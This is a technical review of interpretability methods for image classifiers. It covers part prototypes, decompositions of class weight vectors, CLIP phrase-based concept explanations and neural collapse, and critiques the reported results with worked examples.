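In a classifier of 200 bird species, the other classes strongly affect what a prototype represents. Huang and colleagues describe a chipping sparrow prototype that tends to match the bird's wing but must not match the field sparrow's almost identical wing. They removed this conflict by letting each prototype affect only its own class's score. With ResNet34, consistency rose from 52.9 to 67.5. The pressure to separate classes had apparently made it harder for prototypes to represent parts.

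NMF avoids this pressure at first because it is fit to one class at a time, but the residual reintroduces it. A direct test would compute the consistency of both the initial and final prototypes on pictures of the most similar species. If the chipping sparrow's "wing" prototype no longer marked wings on field sparrows after the adjustment, its label would be too broad.

It would also help to know how much of each final prototype is residual, but Tan and colleagues do not report this. One simple measure is the cosine of the angle between the initial and the final prototype, which is 1 if the direction has not changed. The two exact divisions from the running example show how much it can vary:

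| Division of w = (3, 2, 2) | Cosine for "wing" | Cosine for "beak" |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| (10, 0, 0) + (−7, 2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Both divisions reproduce every logit, but little of the beak part remains in the second. A low cosine between the original and adjusted parts would be a clear warning that the meaning has changed. A high cosine would not prove that the meaning was kept, because a small change in direction can still affect the score if the features vary strongly along it. There is good reason to check, since ResNet34 lost most of its ImageNet accuracy without the residual.

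### Whether people recognise the parts

The bird scores measure where a prototype's heatmap peaks, not whether a person can tell what the prototype represents. In the 2020 study of ICE, a related method, people could often match NMF components to example pictures, but those components contained no residual. The closest evidence on adjusted prototypes comes from networks with built-in prototypes.

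Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, had crowdworkers evaluate six part-prototype networks using photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic members of the cat and dog families. The workers judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the subject, and whether the region it matched in another picture showed the same thing. In a third task, they guessed a network's prediction from its ten strongest prototypes.

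| Network | Prototype acceptable | Matched region similar | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Almost all of TesNet's prototypes looked sensible on their own, but fewer than half of the image regions they matched looked similar to them. Showing only the prototypes can therefore mislead readers about how the network uses them.

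The high figures in the last column are the best evidence defenders of these networks have, but the task was easier than it sounds. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence value, so workers could have picked the class with the most support without looking at the parts. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, just 12% of pictures qualified.

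*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split in a study with 15 people and ten everyday classes. Participants correctly guessed the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but only 27% of those prototypes counted as "totally useful" for identifying the class. A few clear prototypes can reveal the class even when the rest mean little.

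These percentages do not apply to decomposed heads, which have different prototypes and show them differently. Decomposed heads may well still have parts that look plausible but don't match reliably, because this problem isn't limited to networks with built-in prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues also tested ACE, which groups image regions by their features in an already trained classifier. Workers judged two regions from the same group to be similar only 30.6% of the time, less often than for any of the six networks.

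The likely reason also applies to any classifier. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a prototype only needs to be closer than rival prototypes to pictures of the right class, even if it doesn't resemble those pictures much. With a single prototype per class, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven classes of animals, although its prototypes had very little in common with the regions they matched. The residual in a decomposed head also serves to distinguish classes.

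A comparable study of decomposed heads would show people the brightest regions of one final prototype in several pictures and ask whether they see the same part. The study could also include the initial prototypes to measure how much the residual changed the answers.

### Pixels outside the bright region

Even a prototype that always marks the head may depend on other parts of the picture, because each grid position draws on a wider area. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measured how strong this dependence can be in four networks with built-in prototypes.

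One test drew a box around the brightest tenth of the heatmap for the strongest prototype in each bird picture. An optimiser then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to make the prototype's response as weak as possible. If the response depended only on the marked region, it would not change. In one example, it fell by 75%. The bright region can also move to another part of the picture.

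The alterations were chosen to do as much damage as possible, so they show that a prototype can depend on distant pixels but not how often it does so in ordinary photographs. The same mechanism applies to decomposed heads, because their heatmaps come from the same kind of grid, and dividing the weights exactly can't change which pixels influenced each grid position. The four axioms don't rule out this dependence on distant pixels, because they concern only the grid.

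The result for TesNet, the most robust of the four networks, is more encouraging for decomposed heads. TesNet remained about as robust when Sacha and colleagues trained it without the loss terms that keep its prototypes distinct, so they suspect that its similarity measure is responsible. TesNet projects the features onto the prototype, which is close to the dot product in a linear head, while ProtoPNet uses the distance between the two vectors. This doesn't show how a decomposed head would perform, but running the same test on one would be straightforward.

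### Problems specific to retrained networks

Several common criticisms of part prototypes apply less, or not at all, to decomposed heads. Schlinge and colleagues trained three networks with built-in prototypes and evaluated them with 22 measures. In ProtoPNet, a typical bird picture activated 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes to at least a tenth of the strongest response. Removing prototypes that seemed to represent background lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, which suggests that the network had been using some of them. By contrast, in a decomposed head with three prototypes per class, each logit is the sum of exactly three terms.

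Schlinge and colleagues also conclude that prototypes in all three networks tend to cover several body parts. This agrees with the low consistency of 15% to 32% that Huang and colleagues found for ProtoPNet, but the two measures are not comparable because Huang and colleagues look at the part each prototype marks most often, while Schlinge and colleagues average over parts. If that average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always marked only the beak would score just 1/15. The networks Schlinge and colleagues trained were also less accurate than the published originals, partly because they shared one training setup.

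*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, reports that networks with built-in prototypes learn different prototypes in each training run. A decomposed head starts from a fixed classifier, which removes most of this variation, but NMF can still find different parts from different starting values. The review also notes that a match does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate the explanations. Both problems also apply to decomposed heads.

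Defenders of built-in prototypes have two main replies. One is that better training solves much of the problem. Huang and colleagues raised consistency with ResNet34 from ProtoPNet's 15.1 to 70.6 and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%. They found that the two generally rise together, and argue that a network which compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. This argument depends on the prediction passing through the prototypes. In a decomposed head, every way of dividing the weights gives the same accuracy, so optimizing for accuracy does not favor consistent prototypes.

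The other reply is that explanations added after training only approximate the model, as Elhadri and colleagues write in their case for built-in prototypes. An exact decomposition avoids this objection for the logits. Its weakness is the labels, since "wing" may inaccurately describe a vector that reproduces its share of the score exactly.

There are also fewer ways to fix a poor prototype in a decomposed head. Sacha and colleagues reduced the influence of distant pixels by training the network to respond the same way when everything outside the bright region was hidden. Training a finished classifier this way would change the model that the decomposition is meant to explain. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method will struggle to find a prototype for a part if the classifier has not learned distinct features for it.

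## Written phrases as components, 2024 to 2026

The parts that NMF finds have no names, and annotated concept detectors need photographs in which people have outlined each concept. Written phrases avoid both problems. CLIP puts phrases and pictures in one vector space, so the phrase "yellow breast" can serve as a component without any outlined photographs.

An ordinary classifier's features do not lie in CLIP's space, so its head cannot use CLIP's phrase vectors. Classifiers that run on CLIP's own features do not have this problem. For the others, one solution is to train a new network whose features match CLIP's. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and use CLIP only to name components found in its features.

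### A network trained to share CLIP's space

Tan, Zhou and Chen took the first route in *Explain via Any Concept* (2024), published the same year as their part prototypes. Their method, OpenCBM, has three steps.

1. For each class, average the vectors that CLIP gives to its training pictures. The average is the class's target.
2. Train a ResNet18 to classify the pictures and, at the same time, to point each picture's feature vector towards the target of its class. An extra linear layer gives the features as many numbers as CLIP's vectors have. The loss is the usual cross-entropy minus five times the cosine between features and target.
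3. Encode a list of phrases with CLIP's text encoder and fit each class weight vector as a sum of the phrase vectors by least squares. All classes share the same list, and coefficients may be negative.

On the CUB bird photographs, alignment raised the network's accuracy from 79.9% to 83.3%. A linear head on CLIP's own features reached 75.5%. But someone who already has a trained classifier would have to train a new one, and the phrases would explain the new classifier rather than the original.

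The targets also limit what the phrases can describe. If training pulls every photograph of a yellow-breasted chat towards one point, the features keep little information about how the photographs differ, so a phrase's score reflects a typical chat more than the bird in the picture.

To test whether the phrases are connected to the head, Tan and colleagues removed the direction of a class's name from all the class weight vectors and checked whether accuracy on that class fell. Across three trained networks, accuracy fell for an average of 173.6 of the 200 classes. They did not remove random directions or unrelated phrases for comparison, but removing a random direction would probably change little, because it would hold only a tiny share of a weight vector. The class names seem to correspond to something the head uses.

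### Accuracy with 500 to 2,000 phrases

Tan and colleagues drew random samples from LaBo's list of about 10,000 phrases, 50 for each of the 200 species, to see how much of the head the phrases recover. They do not give the dimension of the feature space, but the model they used, CLIP-RN50, produces 1,024-dimensional features.

| Share of the list | Phrases | Phrases per dimension | Accuracy | Squared error, all classes |
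|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.49 | 44.1% | 287.67 |
| 6% | 600 | 0.59 | 61.1% | 232.67 |
| 8% | 800 | 0.78 | 64.0% | 138.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.98 | 80.3% | 68.1 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1.95 | 82.94% | 32.35 |
| Full head | – | – | 83.3% | 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the list contains redundant phrases, since a fifth of it nearly restores full accuracy. But that fifth has almost twice as many phrases as the space has dimensions. The space has 1,024 dimensions, so any 1,024 linearly independent vectors can reproduce every class weight vector exactly, and the last two samples reveal little about the phrases. The first three samples, where accuracy is between 44% and 64%, are more informative.

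Random directions give a rough baseline for the reported errors. On average, k random directions leave a fraction 1 − k/1,024 of the weights' squared length unexplained. Going from 500 to 600 random directions would therefore multiply the error by 0.809, and the reported errors fall by the same factor. If the phrases had behaved like random directions from the start, the squared lengths of the weights would total about 562. The error would then be about 123 with 800 phrases and 13 with 1,000, but the reported errors are 138 and 68.

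So the phrases beyond 600 add less coverage than random directions would, probably because phrases about birds resemble one another. The first 500 may still have done better than chance, depending on the total squared length of the weights, which Tan and colleagues do not report.

The total number of phrases also matters in their worked example. Accuracy for the yellow-breasted chat is 50% with the first three phrases for each class and 94.4% with the first five. They present this as the effect of adding concepts. But all classes share the phrases, so the list grew from about 600 phrases to 1,000, almost as many as the space has dimensions.

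Several phrases in the example are unrelated to the bird, including "small, black and white spider" and "widow is slightly flattened". They probably come from a language model that confused another species in the dataset, Chuck-will's-widow, with a spider. The chat's own phrases influenced the prediction most, but the fit can also use the spider phrases.

OpenCBM's 83.3% accuracy in the paper's main comparison is for the full head, including the residual. The best earlier concept bottleneck model in that comparison reaches 74.3% and has to classify through its phrases. Using only its phrases, OpenCBM exceeds 74.3% with 1,000 of them but not with 800.

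### Random words as a control

Tan and colleagues did not try random phrases, so the closest controls come from heads trained on phrase scores. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored bird photographs against phrases in a 512-dimensional CLIP space and trained a linear layer on the scores. Some phrases came from the language model GPT-3, and others were one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using GPT-3's descriptions. Its accuracy with random words fell only slightly when the number of phrases was cut to 256, but sharply at 64.

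Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases have nearly perpendicular vectors, which together preserve all the information in a picture's features. Any independent vectors would do this, but ones that are almost parallel are hard to use in practice. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", whose vectors point in similar directions, did worse than random words when many were used and better when few were.

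Phrases can do better in this control than in a rebuilt head, because a layer trained on phrase scores can reach any weight vector in the span of the phrases, including the one that classifies best, while OpenCBM's fit has to take the one closest to the existing weights. The difference can be large. After a search for good phrases, Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% on the same birds with 32 phrases, while OpenCBM's head reached 44.1% with 500. The networks differ, but a few phrases can evidently separate the species well without coming close to the weights that a network has learned. Random phrases would probably also do worse in a rebuilt head than in a newly trained one.

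Wang and Paschke also warn that a long list lets a head use phrases regardless of their meaning. In their example, a model recognises cats partly through "body paint" and "doors". To address this, they arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, approximated CLIP's vector for each picture as a non-negative sum of about 5 to 20 words or two-word phrases from a list of 15,000. As a control, they repeated this with 15,000 random vectors. The random sums often fit the picture vectors as closely as the phrase sums did, but the phrases gave clearly better classification accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the phrases capture the content of a picture and miss other information in its vector. When each sum is short, accuracy can therefore distinguish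 meaningful components from random ones even if closeness of fit does not.

### The remaining error and the "melodious song"

With 2,000 phrases in 1,024 dimensions, least squares should leave no error unless the phrases fail to span the space. OpenCBM reports an error of 32.35, almost half of the error with 1,000 phrases. Duplicate phrases could contribute, but about half of the sample would have to be redundant. More likely, an iterative solver stopped early, since such solvers converge slowly when many vectors are nearly parallel. Tan and colleagues do not name the solver. An exact calculation would show whether the solver caused the error. If the error fell to zero, accuracy would rise from 82.94% to 83.3% with the same phrases.

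For shorter lists, they propose a search for the missing concepts:

1. Compute the residual of the class weight vector.
2. Find the phrase whose vector has the largest cosine with the residual, ignoring the sign.
3. Subtract the best multiple of that vector from the residual and remove the phrase from the search list.
4. Repeat until the residual is short enough or the list is empty.

This search never revises earlier coefficients, unlike the one in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. In the running example, w = (3, 2, 2), it first selects "wing", (1, 1, 0), with a coefficient of 2.5, and then "beak", (0, 1, 1), with a coefficient of 0.75. The squared length of the residual falls from 17 to 4.5 and then to 3.375, whereas refitting both coefficients would reduce it to 3. Because the search can use each phrase only once, it can also run out of phrases before reaching the required accuracy, even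 if the phrases span the whole space.

For the yellow-breasted chat, the first phrases found included "tree", from LaBo's list, and "melodious song", from a list of 2,000 phrases that Tan and colleagues generated with a language model. The researchers interpret this as the model closing the gap with more diverse concepts, and suggest that such phrases could inspire experts to discover new knowledge.

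Photographs contain no sound, so "melodious song" cannot literally describe what the classifier detects. CLIP may place the phrase near pictures of songbirds because captions mention both, in which case the vector represents the appearance of birds that sing. The match may also be accidental. Among 2,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best typically has a cosine of about 0.11 with any given residual, and subtracting it would remove just over 1% of the squared length. Because the search always returns a best phrase, the cosine for "melodious song" would have to be well above 0.11 to suggest more than a chance match. Tan and colleagues do not report the cosine or the sign, so the phrase may even count against the class.

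Bhalla and colleagues found that even antonyms do not have opposite vectors in CLIP, so a negative coefficient would be hard to interpret. When they allowed negative coefficients, the fit improved slightly, but the chosen phrases matched human captions less well.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists invalid phrases from three methods' vocabularies for the same birds, including "song is a trill", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A least-squares fit can assign a coefficient to any of these.

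### Naming the components of an ordinary classifier

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which works on already trained networks, needs no special training and leaves the classifier head unchanged. LAD decomposes the network's features. It uses phrases to decide which components to look for, but the components themselves are not phrase vectors.

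For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. The method then draws a small red circle at one grid position of a training picture, asks CLIP how similar the marked picture is to each phrase, and repeats this for every position. The similarities form a table S with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. With the local feature vectors in a table F, LAD looks for a non-negative table P that minimises

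‖F − SP‖²

Ordinary NMF learns both tables on the right, but LAD keeps S fixed and learns only P. The 25 rows of P are vectors in the classifier's feature space. The row for "pointy ears" contains the features that tend to be strong where CLIP's similarity to "pointy ears" is high.

For a new picture, LAD keeps P but discards CLIP's similarities. It fits new non-negative coefficients to the picture's features and arranges the coefficients on the grid as heatmaps. The rebuilt features then go through the original head.

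Akash and colleagues compared LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE. FACE is a later method related to ICE and CRAFT that also trains its components to preserve the classifier's predictions. The comparison used three measures, and higher is better on all of them. Agreement measures how well the predictions from the rebuilt features match those from the original features. The insertion test adds components in order of importance and measures how well the prediction recovers. The deletion test removes them in the same order and measures how much the prediction worsens.

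| Network and data | Measure | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, 500 ImageNet classes | Agreement | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| | Insertion | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.907 |
| | Deletion | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.545 |
| ResNet50, 364 kinds of place | Agreement | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.947 | 0.995 |
| | Insertion | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.887 |
| | Deletion | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 | 0.631 |

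LAD led on insertion and FACE on deletion, but on photographs of the retina LAD led on deletion too, with 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. LAD was also the most stable method on MobileNetV3, a small network on which CRAFT and FACE lost much of their agreement.

To test whether the phrases matter, Akash and colleagues let the program learn S as well, which turns LAD back into NMF. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the phrases guide the method to components that matter to the classifier.

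The ablation shows that fixing S changes which components the method finds. It does not show that the names are right, because it stops fixing the coefficients and stops deriving them from language at the same time. A better control would keep S fixed but compute it from random words or from another class's phrases. FACE and CRAFT also score well on deletion without using language, so phrases are not necessary for a high score.

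A method can also raise its insertion and deletion scores by concentrating a picture's features in its top components, regardless of how those components are named. If a single component held nearly all of the features, inserting it would restore the prediction at once and deleting it would destroy the prediction. This decomposition would score close to the maximum on both tests even though it would explain nothing.

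The contributions LAD shows the user have a similar gap because they leave out the class weights. Each phrase's contribution is a percentage, its share of the rebuilt features as measured by the sizes of its coefficients and its component. A component can therefore make up a fifth of the features and still add nothing to the class's score, or lower it.

The strongest evidence for the names is visual. In several pictures, the heatmap for "maple neck" fell on the guitar's neck, while the heatmap for FACE's leading component fell on a different region each time. Akash and colleagues chose the pictures by a rule set in advance, so they could not hand-pick the best examples. But they did not measure how often heatmaps fall on the named thing across the whole dataset.

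They also report failures. On photographs of skin lesions, most phrases marked the border and the surrounding skin instead of the interior that dermatologists examine, and the deletion score was only 0.418. With a vision transformer, "large ears" marked an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile.

### When decomposing features and decomposing weights give the same logit

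LAD's agreement of 1.000 is far higher than the accuracies of rebuilt heads, such as the 28.4% that a head rebuilt from ten NMF parts per class reached on ImageNet with the same type of network, ResNet34. These figures would be comparable if decomposing the features were equivalent to decomposing the weights, which is true only under certain conditions.

Let Π be the projection onto the span of a fixed set of components. Split the weights into w = Πw + r and the features into z = Πz + u, where r and u are perpendicular to the span. Then

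(Πw)·z = Πw·Πz + Πw·u = Πw·Πz

because Πw lies in the span and u is perpendicular to it. In the same way,

w·(Πz) = Πw·Πz + r·Πz = Πw·Πz

When all classes share one list of phrases and the fit is plain least squares, a rebuilt head applied to the original features gives the same logit as the original head applied to the rebuilt features. OpenCBM meets both conditions. If its solver had converged, OpenCBM's 44.1% accuracy with 500 phrases would also be the accuracy of the original head on features projected onto those phrases.

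The coefficients of projected features differ from picture to picture, but the equivalence still holds because the same matrix computes them for every picture. It fails when the fit treats pictures differently in some other way, for instance by forbidding negative coefficients. The table shows this for w = (3, 2, 2) with the components "wing" and "beak", whose least-squares fit to w is (2, 3, 1).

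| Features z | Original logit | Rebuilt weights | Features rebuilt by least squares | Features rebuilt with non-negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The features in the third row are the sum of those in the first two, so with any fixed weight vector the third logit must be the sum of the other two. This holds in every column except the last, where 2.5 + 2 is not 3, so no rebuilt weight vector could produce that column. High agreement from a non-negative fit therefore does not establish how well a sum of components would replace the weights.

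Choosing different phrases for each picture has the same effect. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, rebuild each picture's CLIP vector from a few phrases selected for that picture and discard the rest. When they classified ImageNet pictures by comparing the rebuilt vectors with the class names, accuracy was 72.89%, against 72.90% with the original vectors. With a newly trained linear layer, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, against 87.38% for a layer on the original features.

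These are excellent results for preserving the features, but each picture can use the phrases that suit it best, while a decomposed class weight vector has one set of coefficients for all pictures. The number of phrases matters here too. Gong and colleagues found that their selected phrases noticeably outperformed randomly sampled ones mainly when the list was short. The 39 volunteers who rated their explanations preferred them to explanations from phrases that a language model had written without seeing the pictures.

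### Each class has its own phrase list

LAD also departs from the equivalence in a more important way, because it builds a separate phrase list and set of components for each class and rebuilds a picture from only one class's set. Akash and colleagues describe pairing each picture with the vocabulary of its class, but they do not explain how to choose the class for a new picture.

This makes agreement much easier to reach. In the earlier example, sled dogs have the features (4, 1, 0) and wolves (5, 0, 1), and the head's weights are (0, 1, −1) for "sled dog" and (0, −1, 1) for "wolf". Each class gets a single component, equal to its typical features.

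| Picture | Component used | Rebuilt features | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sled dog | Sled dog | (4, 1, 0) | Sled dog |
| Wolf | Wolf | (5, 0, 1) | Wolf |
| Wolf | Sled dog | (4.71, 1.18, 0) | Sled dog |

Agreement is perfect when each picture's features are rebuilt from the component of its own class, but only because the choice of component already determines the class. The wolf picture, rebuilt from the sled dog's component, is classified as a sled dog. The head rebuilt from the same two components misclassified the wolf because the two classes were scored against each other on the same picture.

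Real components are more flexible than in this example, and LAD has 25 per class. The example also does not fully explain a score of 1.000, because a ResNet34 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet pictures. If each picture's list were based on its true label, components that only repeated the label would not match the network's predictions on the pictures it misclassifies. The score therefore suggests that either the rebuilding is very accurate or the lists are based on the network's own predictions.

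As a simple baseline, one could replace each picture's features with the average for its assigned class and measure agreement again, which would help show how hard the test is. A stricter test would be to rebuild each picture with the components of the most similar class and check whether the prediction changes.

The vision transformer results show that high agreement can mean very little. Agreement and insertion were both 0.98, but deletion was 0.02. Akash and colleagues point out that the transformer's head reads the class token, which kept its information from the original picture while the method rebuilt only the patches. The predictions rarely changed, largely because they barely depended on the components.

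### Reading CLIP's class vectors through phrases

CLIP can classify pictures without a trained head. It encodes each class name as a vector and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The class-name vectors serve as class weight vectors, and they already lie in the same space as the phrases.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, explain this kind of classifier with a method they call EZPC. They collect several thousand phrase vectors as the columns of a matrix A. Each phrase's contribution to a class's score is its dot product with the picture multiplied by its dot product with the class name. If t is the class-name vector, adding the contributions gives

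(z·a₁)(a₁·t) + … + (z·aₘ)(aₘ·t) = z·(AAᵀt)

So EZPC in effect replaces the class vector t with AAᵀt, a weighted sum of phrase vectors in which each phrase's coefficient is its dot product with t. This sum generally differs from t because it counts the common part of overlapping phrases more than once. In the running example, with "wing" and "beak" scaled to length 1, the formula turns w = (3, 2, 2) into (2.5, 4.5, 2), which overstates the second feature because both phrases contain it.

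EZPC corrects this by training A. One term of the loss keeps each column close to its original phrase, and the other keeps the predictions close to CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested it on pictures from all classes. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracy on the training classes and the accuracy on the remaining classes. Z-CBM and SpLiCE fit phrases to each picture separately.

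| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 28.2% |

EZPC stays within about one point of CLIP on four of the five datasets. Its accuracy on classes absent from training shows that the trained columns do more than memorise the right answers for particular class names. But the phrases outnumber the space's 1,024 dimensions several times over, and Ozdemir and colleagues did not test random phrases.

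They varied the weight λ on matching CLIP's predictions. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was only 35.8% at λ = 0.01, which favours keeping the phrases unchanged. It rose to 63.0% at λ = 0.1, 68.2% at λ = 1 and 69.5% at λ = 10, slightly above CLIP's own 69.3%. In their example pictures, the strongest phrases suited the picture at λ = 1 but included unrelated ones at λ = 100.

This is the most direct evidence in this literature that components lose meaning when they have to reproduce a classifier. The phrases recovered the accuracy only after training had moved them, and moving them further damaged the explanations, although the evidence for this damage is only a few examples. Ozdemir and colleagues do not report how far the columns moved, which the cosine between each column and its original phrase would show.

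Even at the recommended settings, some phrases do not fit. The explanation for the class "Cardinal" contains "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The top ten phrases for a picture of the sea included one about a hammock, which was not in the picture. In a test of location, "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird in 96.7% of indigo bunting pictures, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This is a good result, but the test covered only two phrases and one species.

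### Naming what a linear probe responds to

A linear probe is a small linear classifier trained on the features of a pretrained network. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained one on CLIP's features to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs. They then asked which named concepts the probe's weight vector contains.

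The components come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of vectors, here 8,192 in a 512-dimensional space, and rewrites each input as a sum of a few of them. Each vector is labeled with the closest phrase in CLIP's space. The explanation consists of the phrases whose vectors have the largest dot products with the probe's weights.

With a standard autoencoder, the leading names included "beautiful blonde" but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". Kaushik and colleagues attribute the odd names to vectors that respond only to pictures or only to texts, which the closest phrase doesn't reliably describe. They train their own version on pictures paired with captions and encourage it to represent each picture and its caption with the same vectors. Its leading names included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "young blonde", but also "golden retriever".

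The words "girl" and "woman" point to a known flaw in the dataset, where blonde hair is correlated with gender. A name that matches a problem already established by other means is better evidence than one that only sounds plausible. The probe was the same in both cases, so the strange names came from the dictionary and not from the classifier, though someone who saw only the first list might have concluded that the probe responds to cacti.

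The procedure ranks concepts but does not reconstruct the probe from them. Many of the 8,192 vectors overlap, so multiplying each vector by its dot product and adding the results does not give the probe's weights, and several top concepts may be versions of the same one. Kaushik and colleagues do not report how accurately the named concepts alone would recognise blonde hair.

They did test how well the autoencoder's sparse codes preserve CLIP's ability to match pictures with class names. On ImageNet, accuracy was 30.3% with the standard autoencoder and 37.3% with their version, compared with 68.6% for CLIP itself. They stress that this test measures how well pictures and texts share concepts, and that they are not proposing the codes as a replacement for CLIP's features.

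## Replacing the weights with prototypes close to the data, 2024 to 2026

Most of the methods so far keep the class weight vectors and look for meaningful parts within them. Boubekki and Clemmensen argue that these vectors make poor prototypes because they are poorly aligned with the images of their own class. They replace the linear head with a classifier that compares each image to points in the middle of the data. These points are easy to illustrate with real images, but the new classifier may classify images on a different basis than the old one.

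### Boundaries and centres

Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the average cosine between a class's prototypes and the feature vectors of pictures, separately for pictures in that class and pictures in all other classes, for a ResNet34 trained on three datasets. STL10 contains photographs in ten classes. The single cluster centre is the average of the class's features.

| Vector representing the class | MNIST, own / other classes | STL10, own / other | CUB, own / other |
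|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight vector | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
| One cluster centre | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

The weight vectors have much lower cosine similarity to their own classes than the centres do. But high similarity does not show that a prototype is specific to its class, since ProtoPNet's prototypes are close to every picture of every class. On CUB, similarity to a vector's own class exceeds similarity to other classes by 0.51 for the weight vectors and 0.46 for the centres, so the weight vectors separate the classes at least as well.

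Weight vectors set the boundaries between classes, while a centre marks where a class's pictures lie. In the earlier example, sled dogs have the features (4, 1, 0) for fur, harness and yellow eyes, and wolves have (5, 0, 1). The "sled dog" weights are (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of only 0.17 with the sled dog's features. The cosine is low because fur dominates the features but has zero weight, since both animals have plenty of fur and it doesn't help tell them apart.

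The low cosine is weak evidence about how the head classifies, because adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the cosine without changing any prediction. For example, adding (4.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average of the two animals' features, turns the "sled dog" weights into (4.5, 1.5, −0.5) and raises their cosine with the sled dog's features to 0.99.

### Neural collapse

These measurements seem to conflict with a well-known result. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven datasets for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. They observed four changes late in training:

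1. The features of each class's training images contracted towards the class average.
2. The class averages, after subtracting the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The class weight vectors became proportional to these centred averages.
4. On test images, the head increasingly chose the class with the nearest average.

Most of the apparent conflict concerns the third change, which uses centred averages, whereas Boubekki and Clemmensen do not mention centring the features. Let μ_c be the average of class c and μ the overall average. If collapse were complete, the weights would be w_c = a(μ_c − μ) for some positive number a. Adding aμ to every weight vector would then give aμ_c without changing any prediction. In a fully collapsed network, the scaled class averages are therefore an exact rewriting of the original head, with no residual.

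The published cosines give a rough estimate of how close the CUB network comes to this state. If all feature vectors have length 1, the class average has length 0.93, and its dot product with another class's average is about 0.93 × 0.47, or 0.44. The centred class average then has a squared length of about 0.93² − 0.44 = 0.43, and so a length of 0.65. A weight vector scaled to length 1 has a dot product of 0.51 with its class average and almost 0 with the overall average. Its cosine with the centred class average is therefore about 0.51/0.65 = 0.78, compared with 0.55 before centring. The same calculation gives about 0.72 for MNIST and 0.88 for STL10.

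Centring thus explains about half of the misalignment on CUB. Variation within the classes probably explains much of the rest. Papyan and colleagues restate a result that Webb and Lowe proved in 1990 for heads trained on fixed features with a squared-error loss. With C classes of equal size, the best weights are

w_c = (1/C) Σ⁺(μ_c − μ)

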